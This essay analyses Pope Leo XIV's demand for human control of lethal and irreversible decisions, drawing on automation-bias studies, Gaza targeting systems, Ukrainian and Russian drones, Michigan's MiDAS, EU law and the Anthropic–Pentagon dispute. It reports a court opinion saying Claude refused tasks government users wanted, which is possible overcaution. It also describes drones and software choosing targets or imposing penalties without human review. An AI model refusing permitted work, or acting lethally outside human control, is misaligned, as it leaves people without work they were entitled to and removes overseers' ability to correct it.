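Later experiments by the same group tested possible remedies. Pairs missed problems and followed bad advice as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed problems the aid had missed. Holding people accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy reduced both kinds of error. This gives some support to Leo's demand for "responsible" control, because people who expect to account for a decision seem to check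 it more carefully.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a situation closer to war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. Before the final decision, a robot gave its opinion, which was random. Participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when it disagreed with them. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers about 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

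In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with suggestions from an AI or a human analyst. None of the participants was a trained officer, and no lives were at stake. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Automation bias was worst among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew most. So training may help, but an officer who has had only a short course on a new system might be the most prone to this bias.

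Real soldiers have made the same mistake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as a missile aimed at the battery. According to the British inquiry, the soldiers had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. Because they could have refused to fire, the decision formally counted as human under the lenient reading.

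Deferring to a machine is sometimes the right choice. If software is right 90% of the time and a hurried officer looking at the same picture is right 80% of the time, an officer who overrules the software at random will make the decisions less accurate. Human review improves accuracy when the reviewer has information the software lacks, or has time to find it. An officer without such information can only repeat the software's decision or guess.

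### Lavender

The best-known report of this comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, early in the war that began in October 2023, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

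According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. The wrong names included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. One officer said he reviewed dozens of targets a day, spent about 20 seconds on each and added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in such roles.

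The Israeli army denied this account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. The disagreement may partly be about what to call the software, but the two accounts plainly conflict about what the analysts did. The public evidence consists of testimony from anonymous officers and the army's general statement about procedure.

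If the officers' figures are right, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one person. With an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the people on the list weren't militants, and checking whether each target was a man would have caught few of them.

Reviewing all 37,000 people the system had marked would take 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but the army didn't attack them all, and nobody has shown that officers spent 20 seconds on every one. The estimate of 3,700 people wrongly marked is also uncertain. If the sample was 400 names, for instance, the true error rate could easily have been between 7% and 13%, which would mean roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. The number killed may be lower, because many were never attacked, or higher, because the officers said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

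The army could have reviewed the names more slowly. At ten minutes per name, the whole list would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers could finish in less than six weeks. Ten minutes might still not be enough to discover that a phone had changed hands. But if the account is accurate, this calculation suggests that the army chose a very short review because it wanted targets quickly.

Israel has openly described a different system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the armed forces until January 2023, said that they used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 in a day. He said the armed forces attacked half of them, but didn't say whether people had rejected the rest or had run out of time or bombs.

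The American military has similar ambitions. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how the army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff find targets. About 20 people could do work that had taken some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The corps wanted to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If those 20 people made all the decisions, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each. That is much longer than 20 seconds, but not much longer than the Patriot crew had.

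### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Most of the autonomy documented in Ukraine so far is used for steering. A pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and software guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that such features could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

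These drones satisfy the strict reading of Leo's demand because a person has chosen the particular vehicle. They don't always satisfy the lenient one, because nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, so it would be strange to object to that here. Still, these drones show that being able to stop a weapon is a separate condition from choosing its target, rather than a weaker version of it.

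The Ukrainian security service said that some of the 117 drones used in Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI and detonated automatically when they reached their designated targets. People had chosen the bombers as targets beforehand, so this too is compatible with a human decision to attack them. There is much less evidence of drones that search for people and choose among them. In 2021 UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not report that they had killed anyone that way.

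In the American operations of 2026, AI mostly helped to find and rank targets. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon pushed to use AI-powered systems in Venezuela and Iran, and that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the specific testing of such technology. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools were doing in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

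On the first day of the Iran war, a missile destroyed a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iranian officials counted more than 150 dead. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry blamed old data, from a time when the building had belonged to the naval base next door. That finding doesn't support presenting Minab as a school that AI chose. But a quick approval can't catch this kind of error, because an officer looking at the coordinates and their label would see a military site. To be informed in Leo's sense, the officer would have needed to know how old the label was, or to have had time to ask.

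Cooper's assurance may well be true, but it doesn't show how much the humans contributed. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how long officers spend on each target and how often they refuse one. Armies could also test their officers directly, as airport security managers test screeners by adding pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. During an exercise, an army could put targets it knows to be false on an officer's list and count how many the officer approves.

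## Which decisions outside war does the rule cover?

In n. 198, Leo forbids entrusting lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines. For decisions about work, credit, public services and reputation, which he discusses in nn. 102–105, he accepts that software may play a part but wants a responsible person and a way to appeal. Decisions about liberty don't fit clearly into either group, and it is unclear from his texts what the rule means for hospitals.

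### Freedom beside life

Leo didn't explain in October why he put freedom next to life, but his remarks at the encyclical's presentation in May suggest a reason. Leo XIV (2026) named both death and exclusion as things AI must not serve, and said that decisions about technology "must never be separated from conscience and responsibility". A police cell and a closed border both exclude people by force. Exclusion can also kill, for instance when border officers send a refugee back to a government that wants them dead.

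In both of his examples, the target list and the border database, the official who acts on an entry may never learn who made it or why.

This can happen without any AI. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put her on the American no-fly list. She lost her visa, and it took until 2014 for a federal judge to establish the mistake and order the government to correct its records. Until 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a blacklist of about 270,000 possible fraudsters, many of them listed without good reason. The country's data protection regulator later fined it €3.7 million.

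Software makes such lists easier to produce, and even accurate software can produce a list that is mostly wrong. In an invented example, a border system screens a million travellers, of whom 100 are dangerous. It catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. That 1% is 9,999 harmless people, so only about one flagged traveller in a hundred is dangerous. A border guard who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" will probably assume that 99 in a hundred are. To be informed, in Leo's sense, the guard would have to know the actual proportion.

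### Work, credit and public services

In nn. 102–105, Leo is concerned with people whom software shuts out of ordinary life. Such software may help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a benefit, and may affect what others believe about someone's character. He says a system that excludes people without appeal is not a neutral tool. He also wants the people affected to have someone they can identify, question and require to put the harm right.

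The claim that technology isn't neutral is easy to defend. A bank that uses a credit score has to choose which past borrowers the software learns from, what score is too low for a loan, and whether a refused customer can talk to anyone. Those choices favour some people over others, even if nobody at the bank meant them to. Archbishop Pegoraro of the Pontifical Academy for Life read the encyclical as a reminder that technology is "never neutral when it enters so deeply into work, care" and social life, as quoted in Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro*.

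Leo returned to the subject on 28 August 2026, when he received members of the International Institute of Administrative Sciences after their annual conference in Rome. He told them that one of today's serious problems is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*. Because the institute studies public administration, he probably meant decisions that shape people's lives as well as decisions to end them, though the sentence can be read either way.

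He also complained that these tools are concentrated in the hands of large economic and technological players "which the State struggles to regulate". The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reports that he also warned against sacrificing the good of the human family to private interests. This concentration makes his demand in n. 105 harder to meet. If a benefits office buys its software from a company that keeps the workings secret, a claimant can identify the official who signed the decision letter, but the official may be unable to explain the decision.

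### Forbidden or only supervised?

It is reasonable to treat the two groups of decisions differently because a killing can't be corrected on appeal. A bank that refuses a loan can later reverse the decision, apologise and pay compensation. Leo can therefore let software screen loan applications while forbidding it to select people to kill, without claiming that loan decisions need no conscience.

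It is less clear whether the rule covers decisions about liberty. In October Leo said that certain decisions "must never be delegated" and included those about liberty, but the requirement he then stated was oversight. The answer depends on whether "irreversible" includes years lost in prison, which a court can't give back even if it releases the prisoner. If it does, n. 198 forbids a machine to decide on prison sentences and probably on deportations too. If "irreversible" means only death and permanent injury, those decisions need a responsible person and an appeal, like the decisions in nn. 102–105. The first reading fits Leo's "never" better and is closer to Francis, who worried about judges leaving the final decision to a risk score.

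Some uses of AI may be wrong even with supervision and a way to appeal. In the October text that Marcus reproduces, Leo cited n. 104 on the responsibility to reject some applications of AI altogether, and nn. 105 and 107 on challenging decisions and remedying harm. He named autonomous weapons as an application to ban, but he did not name any civil application.

### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes a similar division, banning a few uses and requiring human oversight for many others. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of their personality, but they may use it to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. They also may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as looking for a missing child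 or preventing a terrorist attack. Unlike the EU, Leo has not named any civil uses that he rejects outright.

The oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to Leo's phrase "effective, informed and responsible", but more specific.

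But most of this isn't in force yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In 2026 it postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. When Leo spoke in October, no European police force had to comply with Article 14.

The Act's exceptions are also widest in the areas Leo took his examples from. If a system identifies someone from their face at a distance, two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but governments that consider this disproportionate can exempt police and border officers. Police and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database. AI components already running in the EU's own large migration and border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. The Act doesn't cover national security or defence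 at all.

Older laws fill part of the gap. Since 2018, the EU's data protection regulation has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it seriously affects them. Exceptions usually come with a right to have a person look at the case. An organization could try to get round this right by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The ruling is very close to Francis's point about letting a machine make the final decision.

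The law on ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visitors who don't need a visa, also comes fairly close to what Leo wants. Its software can flag an application by comparing it with risk indicators or a watchlist. An official must then assess the application individually and may not refuse it automatically because of a risk indicator. A refused traveller can appeal.

European law is weaker on remedies. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The EU's new product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit or is wrongly held overnight in a cell would have to rely on other laws.

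### Forty thousand false accusations in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. It compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. When an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS could spread the money evenly across the weeks. A man who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, lost his job and then truthfully claimed benefits could therefore appear to have earned about $460 a week while claiming them.

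MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. Anyone who didn't answer within about ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. They then had to repay the disputed sum plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a $2,000 discrepancy could become a $10,000 debt before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt.

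After lawsuits and pressure from Congress, the agency reviewed its fraud findings. Robert Charette (2018) reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum:

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | People wrongly accused (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

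The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, so human involvement seems to have helped a great deal. The comparison isn't a fair test, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases, such as those of people who had answered the questionnaire. Even with staff involved, the agency wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people of fraud. An employee who started from the computer's wage figures would have needed to ask the employer for weekly records to discover the mistake.

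The agency stopped making findings by computer alone in 2015 and eventually refunded about $21 million. Claimants sued for damages that same year. The state argued that they couldn't, and the Michigan Supreme Court did not rule for them until 2022. The state then settled for $20 million.

MiDAS followed fairly simple rules and was much cruder than current AI, so the 85% is weak evidence of how often a modern system would be wrong. The other failures did not depend on how advanced the software was. Claimants had a formal right to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the deadline had passed. An appeal of the kind Leo wants would have to come before the penalty, or at least suspend it. The case also shows that a debt can do permanent damage if the correction takes years, even though it looks reversible.

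### When human control costs people their freedom

Unlike Michigan's experience, some evidence suggests that human control can make decisions worse. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied New York City judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to return to court, then simulated the results of letting it decide whom to jail. They estimated that the city could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court appearances.

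Giving judges the prediction as advice might keep the benefit and satisfy Leo, but judges may ignore it. Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score since 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) found that the requirement increased releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. If the New York simulation is roughly right, insisting on a human decision keeps some people in jail who could safely have been released.

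Leo could answer that defendants are owed a hearing from someone who can be persuaded, as Asaro argued about courts. That is a serious reason, but many defendants would presumably rather be released without a hearing. A rule that let software release people on its own, but let only a judge jail them, would protect both interests. The text of nn. 102–105 doesn't seem to exclude such a rule, since the people released would have nothing to appeal. Someone would still have to answer for a release that went badly.

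### Hospitals

Neither the October address nor nn. 198–200 mentions medicine, so these texts don't settle whether the rule covers triage (deciding which patients to treat first) or ending life support. Their wording would fit such decisions, since giving the last ventilator to one patient may cause another's death, which nobody can reverse. But Leo was writing about weapons, whose users intend to kill.

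On life support, the rule adds little to older Catholic teaching. Vatican News (2026) reports that Leo calls euthanasia "gravely illicit" in n. 55 of the encyclical, so neither a doctor nor a machine may choose it. The Catechism (n. 2278) allows doctors to stop treatment that is burdensome or out of proportion to the expected result. It reserves that decision for the patient or, if the patient can't make it, for those legally entitled to act on the patient's behalf, so software may not make it.

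How the rule applies to triage is less clear. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, says that decisions about treatment must remain with a human person and never be delegated to AI (n. 74). It also rejects using AI to decide who gets treatment based mainly on cost or efficiency (n. 75). *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025), written for a congress on AI and medicine, asks more generally that technology not detract from the personal relationship between patients and those who care for them. These texts rule out software that turns patients away by itself, but they don't say how far a nurse with fifty people waiting may rely on software that ranks them. The EU lists emergency triage among the high-risk uses of AI, so it would allow such software with human oversight.

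Taken literally, "irreversible" would rule out implanted defibrillators, which Leo can hardly want; that would be absurd. These devices monitor a patient's heart and give a shock when they detect a dangerous rhythm. If a defibrillator wrongly withholds a shock, the patient may die, and no doctor could act fast enough to replace it. But it acts only for the patient who carries it, and a person consented to it beforehand, whereas triage software ranks one patient's claim against another's. The case for requiring a human decision is much stronger for triage software, though Leo hasn't made this distinction himself.

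## How have armed forces and AI companies responded?

There is no good evidence that Leo's words have changed the policy of any armed force or AI company. In Ukraine, both armies are letting drones do more of the attack by themselves. The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Anthropic has refused to let the American military use its AI in autonomous weapons, but it took that position before Leo published the encyclical, and for different reasons.

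### Why armies want autonomy

The main military arguments are about radio links, speed, manpower and competition. Arkin's claim that machines could make fewer mistakes than soldiers is a fairly small part of the case.

Ukraine puts steering software on its drones mainly because of jamming, though hills or buildings can also block the radio signal as a drone descends. *Без GPS и постоянной связи*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, describes how AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming.

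Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range. Jamming is therefore a good reason for some autonomy, especially at long range, but not for giving up human control everywhere.

Speed matters most in defence. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 drones at Ukraine. In an invented example, 30 drones reach a city within two minutes, and an officer needs 10 seconds to check each one before a gun fires. One officer can approve only 12 shots in that time. Three officers could check all 30 drones, but the attacker can add drones more easily than the defender can train officers. Leo has no obvious reason to object to automatic fire here, as with a ship's missile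 defence, but he would have one if the same gun could fire at the people who launched the drones.

Commanders also want to send machines into danger instead of soldiers. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken a Russian position and captured its defenders using only drones and ground robots. People steered those machines remotely, so sparing soldiers doesn't always require autonomy. But one pilot normally flies one drone, and autonomous software could let one operator direct several. That matters to Ukraine, which has far fewer people than Russia.

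The last argument is that an enemy will build these weapons anyway. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, asks how a country fighting for survival should weigh ethics against the need for such weapons. McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) treats the war as a race between the two sides. A ban that only one side obeyed could lead to more deaths on that side. This is a reason to doubt that a treaty would work, but it doesn't show that the weapons are acceptable.

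### What the drones in Ukraine do alone

"AI drone" can mean anything from a drone with software that helps steer it to a weapon that searches for its own targets. The descriptions below come from the manufacturers or from press reports that rely on their accounts, except for the V2U, which Ukrainian military intelligence described after examining captured examples.

| System | What a person does | What the machine does alone |
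|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 module (Ukraine) | Flies the drone and picks the target on a screen | Steers for roughly the last 500 metres |
| Swarmer software (Ukraine) | Sets the target area and authorises the attack | Plans routes and decides which drone strikes and when |
| Sky Sentinel gun turret (Ukraine) | Switches it on and monitors it | Finds, tracks and shoots at incoming drones |
| Saker Scout (Ukraine) | Chooses where to send it | Can find and attack military vehicles |
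| V2U (Russia) | Launches it towards an area | Searches for a target and selects it |

The TFL-1 satisfies the strict reading of Leo's rule, but Swarmer's software is harder to classify. The drones are only dividing up the work if the operator has marked a particular trench, but may be choosing whom to kill if the marked area is a square kilometre. The Saker Scout and the V2U can both act as autonomous weapons in the diplomats' sense. Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had already attacked without a human operator, on a small scale.

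The most serious recent allegation is that Russia lets AI choose the final target in drone attacks. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators studied the wreckage from this and other attacks and think they can prove the allegation, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

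Ukraine has an interest in accusing Russia, but physical evidence is better than the anonymous claims common in this subject. Investigators can recover a drone's computer and software and work out what it was able to do. They will find it harder to tell from the wreckage whether the software or a person chose the petrol station. If the investigators are right, this is the kind of attack that Leo wants states to ban, and the machine's choice led to the deaths of people who weren't its target.

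Ukraine seems to have tried something similar earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that in a test about two years before, drones had found and hit targets by themselves after launch and may have killed people. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, reports the deaths as possible, although her headline presents them as certain. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) has an equally definite headline but quotes Kokhanovskyi stressing that this was only a test and that Ukraine never put the system into use. He supplied the technology, so he should know, but nobody seems to have published evidence confirming the deaths.

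Both countries have probably tested weapons that choose their own targets, and either may have killed people with them. The military case for autonomy is strongest when a person still chooses the target and the weapon handles tasks such as steering through jamming.

### The Pentagon's new command

On 30 September 2026, a month before Leo's address, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. In a memo of 30 November, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project to create the command, said they want to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

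Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, and the Pentagon plans to talk to lawmakers by the end of December about the powers it wants. West and Strasiser added that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. That might allow much of the work to start, but a full command would still need the legislation.

Each armed service will set up its own component of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which originated in a memo of 1 October, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*.

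The word "autonomous" in these names doesn't tell us whether machines will choose whom to kill. West and Strasiser describe the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground making every decision. Directive 3000.09 still governs weapons without such a pilot. But the mission statement doesn't mention human judgement. It does call for "persistent combat power" and for "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. Heyns feared that large numbers of cheap weapons would make force easier to use, whoever selects the targets.

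No government seems to have replied publicly and directly to Leo's appeal, apart from anything diplomats said in Geneva. Silverman emailed the White House the day after the address, and her article includes no reply. American officials have argued with Leo before, but Vance's criticism in April concerned just war and Iran, not who should control a weapon. Officials may have stayed silent this time because they disagreed, or because they saw no advantage in another public argument with an American pope.

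### Anthropic against the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But its terms for the military always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

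In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept these two but gave up most of the others. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

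Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation for which he eventually relied on two different laws.

Hegseth's main complaint was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also feared that Anthropic could change Claude's behavior, or that Claude might stop working during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record connect this episode with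 the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was more about who sets the limits than about any planned weapon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government on this ground, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". The argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no such power over a company's chief executive.

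Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought a promise to obey the law wasn't enough, because AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing laws hadn't anticipated. Anthropic said that its restrictions existed only in the contract. It said it couldn't see what the military asked Claude, or change or switch off a model once the military had it.

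The courts have reached different conclusions. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its own product. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here".

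On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. The law that Lin considered is about an *adversary* who might sabotage a system. The appeals court applied a broader law from 2018, under which the majority thought Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic may be unable to alter a model the military already has, but it decides how each new version behaves, and the military will need new versions.

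The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. That is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation, even allowing for the different laws. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the opinion, Claude had also refused tasks that government users wanted done. Lin gave such refusals less weight. The incident she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem.

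Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons or whether such weapons are morally right.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the second designation stands, so the military and its contractors can't use Claude in military systems.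 Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Anthropic's position is narrower than Leo's. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the company objects to autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough for them. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". A sufficiently reliable model would resolve Amodei's objection but not Leo's. Anthropic's two restrictions also don't cover targeting support systems, so the company could accept the "target list" that troubled Leo in October, provided a person approved the strikes.

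### What the other companies have written

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The terms it published allow all lawful purposes, but OpenAI's AI will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's directive permits some autonomous weapons, this restriction may not exclude much.

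OpenAI replied that it had other protections. It would run its models only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so a later change in Pentagon policy shouldn't loosen it. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater". OpenAI's general usage policy, as revised in October 2025, is much stricter than the Pentagon agreement and forbids customers from using its services to develop or use weapons.

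Google once had a rule closer to Leo's. In 2018, after employees protested its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Its current principles include "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law, but don't list any weapon it would refuse to work on.

Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services requires appropriate human oversight when a system could injure someone or seriously affect their rights. This general rule for customers is close to the lenient reading of Leo's demand, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in 2019 that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies have elected to protect their freedom. In September 2025, however, the company cut off some services to an Israeli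 military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

Anduril, an American company that makes drones and other weapons, rejects the idea that autonomy is the main danger. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, argues that a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank is not morally better than a smarter weapon. He also thinks elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use technology, and Hegseth makes the same argument against Anthropic. Anduril has no well-known list of forbidden military uses like Anthropic's.

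Some of Anduril's products keep a person in charge of choosing the target. When the company introduced its Bolt-M attack drone in 2024, it said that the operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. The drone can then finish the attack even if it loses its link to the operator. Used that way, Bolt-M meets the strict reading of Leo's rule, although Anduril never adopted the rule.

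These texts aren't equally binding. A company can rewrite a principle on its website whenever it likes, as Google did, but changing a contract normally requires the other party to agree. The full terms of military contracts are often secret, so a company's practice may be stricter or looser than its public policy.

### Agreement or influence?

Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the encyclical's presentation on 25 May, while his company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reported the two facts together, and a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was following the Pope or that he was endorsing the company.

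The encyclical can't have caused Anthropic's refusal. The company's military terms already contained both restrictions in 2025, and Amodei refused to drop them three months before Leo published the encyclical. Francis had stated the rule in 2024, so an earlier Catholic influence is possible, but Amodei explained his refusal in terms of reliability and democratic values. The invitation to Olah shows that the Vatican and Anthropic wanted to talk, and it may have helped both, but it isn't evidence that either changed its policy.

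A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 16 March, a few days after employees of OpenAI and Google did the same, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The theologians were supporting a position the company already held. Their side lost in that court, though on questions of procurement law and free speech that their moral arguments could hardly have settled.

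Good evidence that Leo influenced a policy would be a government or company that changed course after he spoke, with some sign that his words were a reason, such as a reference to the encyclical or an official's account of the decision. The Pentagon's plans do not qualify, because they continued on the course Hegseth had set in September. The Senate committee's stricter rules on human control are a better candidate, since the committee finished them sixteen days after the encyclical appeared. But Congress had been arguing about autonomous weapons for years, so the timing alone does not show that Leo influenced the rules.

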